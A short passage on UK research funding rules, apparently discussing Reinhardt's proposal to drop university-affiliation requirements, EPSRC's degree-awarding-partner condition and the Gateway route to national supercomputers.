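Reinhardt proposes that funders let new kinds of institution compete for funding and stop requiring a university affiliation. EPSRC's call had a similar requirement that every bid include an organisation that can award degrees, so an independent institute with an early idea could take part only alongside a university. The Gateway route to Britain's supercomputers has no such condition, but it does not fund salaries.
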